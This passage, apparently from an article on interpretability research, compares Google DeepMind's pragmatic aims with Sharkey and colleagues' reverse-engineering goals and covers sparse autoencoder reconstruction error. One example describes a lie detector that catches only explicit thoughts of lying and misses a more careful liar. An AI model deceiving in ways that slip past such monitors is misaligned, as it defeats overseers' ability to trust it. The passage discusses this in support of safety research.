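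The team would judge complete reverse engineering by the same standard. It spent much of 2024 reducing the error in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions of activations, but the error remained substantial, and the team found it hard to say what the reduction meant in practice. The companion piece adds that researchers at Google DeepMind do not think near-complete understanding is necessary for a significant impact. This programme could therefore succeed even if all the arguments for the stronger claim were right. Its main risk is choosing a poor proxy. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss a more careful liar.

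Sharkey and colleagues still aim to reverse engineer networks, but like Google DeepMind, they want the results to beat simpler methods on real tasks. Reverse engineering also requires finding the right parts, so the XOR circuits and the weekday circle are a bigger problem for them than for a team that only needs a method to work.
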